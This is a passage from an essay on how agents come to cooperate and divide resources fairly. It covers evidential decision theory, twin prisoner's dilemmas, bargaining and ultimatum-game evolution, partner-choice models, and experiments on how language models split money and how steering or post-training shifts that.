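The main theorems describe how such agents behave in the long run. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions indicate, and these beliefs correctly predict what the agent will see. In a repeated game where everyone sees all the moves, agents provably come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, given enough time, if they have a grain of truth and give every possible history some probability.

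If the agents also start from the same beliefs, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium, in which they agree on what a departure from their policies would indicate. A weaker result holds in environments where agents observe different things.

Another theorem concerns the agents' initial beliefs, which follow a form of Occam's razor in which a universe whose shortest description has K bits gets a probability of about 2^(−K). If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, while two copies take little more than 1,000. Any particular universe with two copies is therefore vastly more probable than any particular universe with two unrelated agents of that size. But there are also vastly more possible unrelated partners, so this argument makes a copy a serious possibility, not a near certainty.

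This simplicity prior provably links an agent's policy to its environment, whatever programming language determines the description lengths. For some pairs of policy and environment, the link can be arbitrarily strong. This result doesn't establish that agents will expect enough similarity to cooperate.

### How two identical agents can keep defecting

One of the paper's examples shows how much cooperation depends on the strength of that expectation. Two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent's reward is 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. They care only about the current round, so the threat of retaliation has no effect. Each agent initially assigns probability α to its partner being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the partner's policy being drawn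 independently from a wide range of policies.

Cooperating gains 1 if the partner is a copy and loses 1 if it is unrelated, so an agent cooperates once it thinks a copy is more likely than not. If α is below one half, both begin by defecting. Because they are identical, their moves always match, and each match is further evidence that the partner is a copy. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

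α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ)

where mₖ is the share of policies in the range that would defect for k rounds against a defector.

Suppose α is 0.1 and 5% of the policies would defect forever, while half of the others still defecting would switch to cooperation in each round. The probability that the other agent is a copy is 0.40 after three rounds and just over 0.50 after four, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If 20% of the policies would defect forever, the probability never rises above 0.36, so the agents defect forever even though they are copies.

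Both outcomes are consistent with the convergence theorem. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' actual policies. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under some assumptions about similarity, so mutual defection can be an embedded equilibrium as well as a subjective one.

Agents can also be wrong about similarity and never find out. Suppose an agent always cooperates because it believes that if it defected, its neighbour would too. Its forecasts of mutual cooperation keep coming true, but it never tests what would happen if it defected. The problem is worse in environments where agents must also learn what their rewards are. The researchers prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that departing from its habits would be a sign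 that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards, so it never departs from them and never learns otherwise. Random exploration could correct such beliefs, but it could also do the agent lasting damage.

Cooperation can also come from a mistaken belief about causes. In a variant of the example, standard agents come to cooperate because they think the environment copies their moves. An observer who sees two agents cooperate can't tell whether each agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other's choice or as a cause of it.

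No computer could run these ideal agents. The researchers expect practical approximations to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain. An agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, as a practical one might, may never reach its best response, even with the simplicity prior. The theory also requires all agents to consult the same oracle, which in effect coordinates their forecasts in advance.

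### Should one cooperate with a twin?

The theorems assume the evidential rule, which philosophers have disputed for more than fifty years. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, describes two separated prisoners who can each take $1,000. Each also receives a million dollars if and only if the other leaves the thousand. Lewis argues that this is the same as Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In that problem, a person can take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1,000. The closed box contains a million only if a reliable predictor expected the person to leave the thousand. In Lewis's version, a similar prisoner replaces the predictor, because each prisoner's choice is evidence about the other's.

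The two prisoners don't have to be very similar. Leaving the thousand has the higher conditional expected value when the probability that their choices match is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller sum divided by the larger. With these sums, the threshold is 0.5005. For the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, r is one half and the threshold is 0.75. The formula doesn't apply directly to the berry patch, because defecting there gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

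Lewis would take the thousand even if the two prisoners were certain to choose alike. Whether he gets the million depends on the other prisoner, whom he cannot affect, so taking the thousand leaves him $1,000 better off either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* likewise calls cooperation with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so.

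The main argument for cooperating is that people who do so fare better. At the berry patch, twins who cooperate get 3 each, and twins who defect get 1 each. Lewis accepts that those who leave the thousand will probably get their million. Causal theorists reply that such situations reward irrational choices, and that a twin who got 3 would have got 5 by defecting. Their opponents answer that if the twins are certain to match, nobody can get 5, and the only choice is between 3 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this oversimplifies, because certainty about the match does not make either choice depend on the other. When imagining the agent choosing differently, causal theorists hold the twin's move fixed, while evidential theorists let it change along with the agent's.

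Causal and evidential decision theorists each have a case that troubles the other side. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a fondness for walking, and walking itself is harmless. Giving up walks would be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it would not prevent the illness, so giving them up seems foolish. Some evidential theorists reply that a person who notices the fondness already has evidence of the gene, and going for a walk adds none. But similar reasoning might undermine cooperation with a twin if an agent can predict the twin's action from its own inclinations before it chooses.

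Causal theorists have to explain why their agents would often want to be different. They can accept that, before the predictor makes its forecast, it is rational to become disposed to leave the thousand, even though leaving it later is irrational. A commenter on the essay *Can you control the past* objects that this helps only with predictions made after the change. A causal agent that rewrote its own decision rule would still ignore correlations that existed before the rewrite, such as its correlation with a copy made earlier.

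Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "superrational" for players who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Demski's *Superrationality* describes this as reasoning as though one controlled the other player's policy in a symmetric game. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* defends cooperation while keeping ordinary ideas about causes. Spohn's agent includes its own present and future decisions in its causal picture, instead of treating its action as uncaused.

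Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues take a related view. They accept that the causal rule is right for an agent separate from the world it models, but argue that a real agent's deliberation is part of that world, so treating its choice as an outside intervention would ignore evidence about similar agents. This is a good argument for using one's own choice to predict a twin's. It is less decisive about how to act, because a causal theorist can make the same prediction and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

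### Partners who are different or powerless

Cooperation of this kind involves no concern for the other agent's welfare, because the comparison between 3p and 5 − 4p contains only the agent's own payoffs. Lewis notes that a replica could be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. If the beads matched an agent's moves reliably enough, the agent would have the same reason to cooperate with them as with a living twin.

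Like the self-interested agents described earlier, an evidential agent exploits a partner that it knows will cooperate unconditionally, because its own choice gives it no further evidence about what that partner will do.

A neighbour that thinks differently has no protection from defection either. If its moves match the agent's only 60% of the time, the expected reward is 1.8 for cooperating and 2.6 for defecting. The agent may know exactly what this neighbour wants and how much the loss will hurt it, but neither fact affects the calculation.

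Similarity between agents may not help a neighbour that has no choice to make. Suppose an agent has four berries and can keep them all or give two to a hungry neighbour who has nothing. The agent loses two berries by giving, and however alike the two are, the neighbour can't do anything to benefit the agent in return.

Similarity could still matter if the agent expected to go hungry later and depend on someone like itself. Giving now would then be evidence that the other agent will give when their positions are reversed. If giving two berries raised the probability of receiving two later from 0.1 to 0.9, and each berry was worth 1 to a fed agent and 2 to a hungry one, the agent would give up 2 and gain an expected 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. An agent that expects always to be the one with the food doesn't have this reason to share it.

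## Whether fair division emerges from predicting others

A neighbour who can only wait for a gift has little power over the agent with the food, but one who helps gather it can refuse to help next time or work with someone else. Two agents who agree to work together still have to settle how much each gets.

"Fair" can refer to at least three different divisions. Suppose Ada and Ben gather 10 units of berries together, with Ada picking 4 and Ben 6. Without Ada, Ben would have picked 4 units at another patch, while Ada had nowhere else to go.

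| Rule | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 |
| Shares in proportion to contribution | 4 | 6 |
| Shares that reflect bargaining position | 3 | 7 |

All three divisions leave both of them better off than working apart, and so would a division that gave Ada a single unit. So we can't tell from their cooperation which rule they follow, if any. In the Cleanup game, the benevolent agents that produced the most apples included one that earned nothing.

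### An ultimatum game over ten units

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is 10 units, and a selfish proposer has learned from past games how often responders accept each of four offers.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Expected gain |
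|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 9 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 7 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 6 | 5.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 |

The proposer does best by offering 4. Its objective is only its own gain, and it offers a nearly equal division because responders refuse low offers and it predicts those refusals. If it predicted that responders would accept every offer, it would offer 1 and keep 9. Someone who saw only the offer of 4 might wrongly think that the proposer valued fairness.

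The dictator game tests whether an agent dislikes having more than the other player, because the recipient can't refuse the offer. A selfish dictator gives nothing, while one with this dislike may still give half.

Better prediction can make a selfish proposer less generous. If responders who accept an offer would also accept any larger one, the table implies that the smallest offer they would accept is 1 unit for 20% of them, 3 for 40%, 4 for 25% and 5 for 10%. The remaining 5% would refuse all four offers. A proposer that could tell these responders apart would offer each the least they would accept. Its expected gain would rise from 5.1 to 6.6, and the responders' average gain would fall from 3.4 to 2.9.

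### Why responders refuse

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) summarises experiments from several countries in which most proposers offered 40 to 50% of the sum and about half of responders rejected offers below 30%. A responder who refuses 1 unit out of 10 loses that unit, and the proposer loses 9. A responder that cares only about its own reward in a single game should accept any positive offer, and ordinary reinforcement learning would push it towards doing so.

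People may refuse low offers out of habit, because they are used to repeated dealings in which a refusal can bring a better offer next time. They may also refuse out of rivalry, but Nowak and colleagues cite a calculation that this motive matters only in very small groups. In a group of N people, rivalry justifies refusing only offers below 1/N of the sum, which for ten people means less than 1 unit out of 10.

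Responders may also dislike getting less than the proposer. According to *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game*, economic models based on this dislike assume that it outweighs the small gain from a low offer. With the inequity-aversion term from earlier, a responder accepts an offer x only if x > α(10 − 2x). If α is 1, it refuses anything below about 3.3 units.

This dislike could have evolved. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, simulated agents that competed for limited resources. An aversion to getting less than others came to dominate, and it led agents to punish others even though this lowered their own payoffs. If refusals have the same origin, a selfish proposer learns to make fair offers because the responder has a social preference.

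### How outside options change the split

Bargaining theory deals with two parties who can both hold out. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division x and y that maximises

(x − d₁)(y − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the parties' outside options, meaning what each would get without an agreement. When they divide a fixed sum, each receives its outside option plus half of what remains. With 10 units and outside options of 0 and 0, the split is 5 and 5. With outside options of 4 and 0, 6 units remain, so the split is 7 and 3.

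An observer that didn't know about Ben's other patch would predict an equal split. Learning about the patch would make its prediction more accurate and less equal. If Ben had wrongly believed that he had no alternative, learning the truth would lead him to ask for 7 instead of 5. An accurate model of power can therefore make shares less equal.

Such a model can also give an agent a reason to weaken its partner. If Ada stripped the other patch before they bargained, Ben's outside option would fall to 0 and her share would rise from 3 to 5. The division would then be equal, but few people would call her method fair.

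Like a plain geometric mean, the solution doesn't depend on the scale of either agent's rewards, so it isn't affected by which agent wants the berries more.

### Reputation as a reason to refuse

To find out when a willingness to refuse could spread, Nowak and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players. Each player inherited two numbers, the share p it offered as proposer and the smallest share q it accepted as responder. In each generation, it played each role about 50 times with random partners. Players then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, with small random changes to p and q. When players knew nothing about each other's past, both numbers fell close to zero.

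In another version, a fraction w of the population hears about every accepted offer. A proposer offers its usual share or the lowest share it knows the responder has accepted, whichever is smaller. It occasionally offers slightly less, to find responders who will accept it. Because accepting a low offer leads to more low offers, a responder can protect its reputation by refusing. As w increased, p and q both moved close to one half, even though no two players had to meet twice.

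A simplified game with only a high and a low offer shows why information about responders matters. If everyone offers the high share, responders who would accept the low one do as well as those who would refuse it. Responders who would accept it can therefore become common by chance, and proposers then do better by making low offers. But if proposers sometimes discover who accepts low offers and give them less, these responders immediately do worse than those who refuse.

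Suppose the high offer is 40% of the sum and the low offer is 10%, and players who make the high offer reduce it by an average of 10 percentage points when the responder would accept the low one. If every player is either fair, meaning they offer and demand the high share, or offers and accepts the low share, the fair players take over as long as they start as more than 30% of the population.

In the simulation, responders' demands can evolve, and proposers' knowledge of what a responder will accept makes it profitable for responders to demand more. This knowledge had the opposite effect in the earlier example, where demands were fixed and proposers used it to pay responders less.

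The equal split also depends on a restriction. Nowak and colleagues excluded players who would demand more as responders than they kept as proposers, so p + q could not exceed 1. They report that without this limit, very good information leads to offers of almost the whole sum. A responder known to refuse anything less in effect sets the offer. Information therefore shifts bargaining power to the responder, and the restriction stops this shift near an equal split.

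### Proportional shares through partner choice

Agents can also respond to a bad deal by leaving. *Free to choose* contrasts switching to a new partner with strategies for controlling a partner's behaviour, such as tit for tat. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) simulates what happens to partners' shares when they contribute different amounts and can choose whom to work with.

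Their population has 500 individuals. While working with a partner, some produce 1 unit at each step and others produce 2. When two meet, a randomly chosen one sets how they would divide their output. The other knows the terms in advance and either accepts them or waits for someone else. Individuals inherit the shares they give and the smallest shares they accept, both of which can depend on how productive each partner is. At the start, everyone gives nothing and accepts any share.

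When new partners were easy to find, shares evolved to match contributions. Less productive individuals gave 66% of the joint product to more productive partners, who gave them 33%. Equally productive partners split the product evenly.

Outside options explain these figures. Two highly productive individuals make 4 units together and can expect 2 each, so one of them will work with a less productive partner only for at least 2 of the 3 units the pair makes. The less productive partner could get 1 unit with another less productive individual and has no reason to accept less. The two outside options add up to the whole 3 units, which leaves nothing to bargain over.

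When new partners were hard to find, the individuals who set the terms kept most of the product, whatever each had contributed.

Debove and colleagues also let productivity vary continuously between 1 and 2, and replaced the inherited shares with small neural networks. The networks evolved the same proportional rule, although individuals rarely if ever met the same combination of contributions twice. Selection adjusted the networks' weights according to how much their owners earned, not how well the networks predicted anything.

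The model assumes that everyone reliably knows potential partners' terms and that families or camps don't limit the choice of partner. It also can't separate contribution from bargaining position, because more productive individuals always have better outside options. By the same reasoning, a productive worker with nobody else to work with would get a small share, and someone unable to contribute would get nothing.

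Real societies do not always follow the rule. Hunter-gatherers often share meat in ways that don't seem to depend on how much each person contributed. Debove and colleagues suggest that people care less about their exact share once they are full, or that good hunters are rewarded later and in other forms.

### A sense of fairness or a concern for reputation

Debove and colleagues argue that natural selection has in effect taken the place of bargaining by giving people a genuine sense of fairness. People's motive for being fair is not self-interested, even though it evolved because it benefited those who had it.

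*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* disputes this, because a fixed preference for fair shares would sometimes make people give away more than their reputation requires. If a community expects a high-born hunter to give a low-born partner no more than a third of the game, the hunter can keep a good reputation by giving exactly a third. A concern for reputation would be enough to produce this behaviour, and would support an unequal custom as readily as an equal one.

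People look for fairness in partners. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) let people choose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they had shared. If both were equally fair, people usually chose the richer one, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was likely to change. That makes sense if choosers are predicting what they will receive, since a rich partner may lose the money and stay stingy. Children, by contrast, seem to put efficiency ahead of fairness, judging by the title *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game*.

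### Fairness as a familiar pattern

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to deriving fair division from prediction alone, by treating it as a habit of completing patterns. It models people as if each had a language model in the brain that produces a likely continuation of the situation so far. The researchers call this predictive pattern completion. In this theory, people reproduce conventions because of precedent, and a norm is behaviour that a community encourages through its customary patterns of approval and disapproval.

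A selfish proposer in the ultimatum game uses its predictions of others to find the most profitable offer. A pattern completer instead predicts what someone in its own position would do, and does that. If it has usually seen people divide equally the berries they found by luck, and divide by contribution the berries they picked together, it will mostly do the same. It then follows two rules of fairness without calculating its gain or caring how the other person fares.

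An agent that learns to divide things by predicting others is only as fair as the examples it learned from. If low-born hunters got a third in those examples, it would give them a third. Leibo and colleagues accept that shared standards of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour as well as support cooperation.

Critics could also object that precedent can explain why a custom lasts, but not why rewarding people by contribution appears in many separate societies, including hunter-gatherer societies. It is not obvious why disapproval would matter to an agent that only continues patterns. The agent also needs some way to decide which precedent applies when a new situation resembles two old ones.

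Leibo and colleagues want their theory judged by its usefulness and don't claim that it describes how humans "really are". Language models offer one way to test it, because pretraining teaches them to complete patterns in text.

### How language models divide money

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight language models ten neutral wordings of the dictator game, ten times each. Most models centred on an equal split, and when they departed from it, they usually gave away more than half. The exception was a small Qwen model, which more often favoured itself. People give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-study the researchers cite.

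In an earlier experiment, *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023), OpenAI's text-davinci-003 shared a median of 30%, close to the human figure. Three smaller models shared 1% or less, but they were also worse at choosing the higher payoff when nobody else was involved, so their low figures are poor evidence of selfishness.

The even splits in the 2025 study sometimes depended on wording. Google's Gemini gave away far more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", which concern for the recipient would not explain, since the two mean the same thing. Gemini also became more generous as the sum grew, while people tend to become less so.

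*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people did in the dictator game, but all except DeepSeek were willing to accept less than people would in the ultimatum game. GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 simulations.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's Gemma also shared generously and was willing to accept any positive offer. Its estimated dislike of being ahead (0.54) was stronger than its dislike of being behind (0.45), whereas people usually show the reverse. Two such models would treat each other well. But a selfish proposer that learned to predict one of them would offer 1 and keep 9, as in the earlier example.

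*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that steering models towards sadness or disgust made most of them refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often, as these emotions do in people. It suggests that the models may have learned this from their training data, because researchers have written so much about the game. The same could be true of any human-like result in these games.

### Changing a model's generosity from inside

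In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal causes of giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% by default, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to find features that differed between the generous and selfish prompts.

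They then ran the model with the generous prompt but set 328 of these features to their values from the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Changing the same number of features drawn at random from a less relevant group reduced giving by only 0.6 points. The features with the strongest effect were more active in tasks that required multi-step reasoning than in tasks that relied on quick associations.

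Zhang and colleagues also combined a larger set of features into a single direction and steered the model along it in other games. Steering towards generosity raised the share the model invested in a trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and steering the other way reduced it to 2.8%. The model's answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed.

In the ultimatum game, steering towards generosity raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept. Altruism doesn't easily explain the higher minimum, because refusing an offer leaves the proposer with nothing. A preference for equal division, or a learned pattern of even splits, fits both changes better.

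### What pretraining contributes

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the eight models that Einwiller and colleagues tested were all trained further after pretraining, so their even splits might come from later training on answers that people approve of rather than from predicting text. The best comparisons between base models and their further-trained versions measure related abilities, not how the models divide money.

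Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 such pairs predicted people's choices. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with each round, and the models predicted whether a person would accept. The base model predicted better in 75 of 79 valid comparisons.

In the first round, however, the further-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32. They also won 57 to 14 on a different set of games that people played only once. Shapira and colleagues conclude that later training shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. This makes the predictions more accurate when people behave conventionally, but less accurate once they start to retaliate or return favours.

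The pattern extends beyond games. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 26 million responses from psychology experiments and found that base models almost always predicted people better than their post-trained versions did. The average difference was small, but it was larger in newer generations of Qwen models. Pretraining seems to teach a model much about how people respond to each other, including when they refuse an offer, but this knowledge doesn't determine what the model itself would offer.

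Further training did not make models more cooperative in repeated games. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for 200 rounds, using three training stages from each of seven model families. In one game, players could keep a unit of money or put it into a pool that grew and was then split equally among everyone. When the models could see up to forty past rounds, the base models contributed 57 to 60% of the time, depending on the payoffs, and the fully trained versions contributed 31 to 42% of the time.

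The same order appeared in a trust game, where two players decide whether to return part of what an investor's money earned them. An even split in a dictator game therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will share the costs and gains of repeated cooperation. But the base models' higher rates may not reflect concern for others. Their contributions hardly changed as contributing became more expensive, so some of their choices may have been close to arbitrary.

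### What children learn and what they start with

Simulations can't show whether people inherit a sense of fairness or learn it. Debove and colleagues point out that the same model can describe genes passing to offspring or customs passing between people who imitate each other. They favour the view that the sense of fairness is inherited, and cite experiments in which infants as young as 12 months react to unequal treatment.

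An infant can learn a lot in a year of watching others. If an infant reacts to an unequal division with surprise, the surprise shows only that it expected something else. An infant who had mostly seen equal sharing could be surprised without disliking the division, just as a network can have a large prediction error without preferring any outcome.

Older children provide better evidence against simple copying. Debove and colleagues cite work in which preschoolers considered merit when dividing things, and children rejected conventional rules that violated principles of fairness. A child who only copied local conventions would have no reason to reject those rules. But the children who rejected them might have learned a more general pattern of fair treatment elsewhere and applied it to the rules.

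Differences between cultures don't settle the question either. Debove and colleagues argue that people could share one inherited rule but apply it to different beliefs about who contributed what or what kind of situation they are in. The same person may expect pay for every extra hour at work but not track who does what on a camping trip with strangers. A pattern completer that had learned separate customs for work and for camping would behave the same way.

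A preference for those who help others would be a more direct sign of an early social motive. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and the infants preferred the helper. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger replication by 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Only 49.3% preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.9% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

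According to the ManyBabies4 project's website, the laboratories repeated a version with videos, whereas the 2007 infants watched a live puppet show. The preference might also be weak or develop later. The result still weakens the case that infants already favour helpers in their first year, and a preference that appeared later could come from experience as well as maturation.
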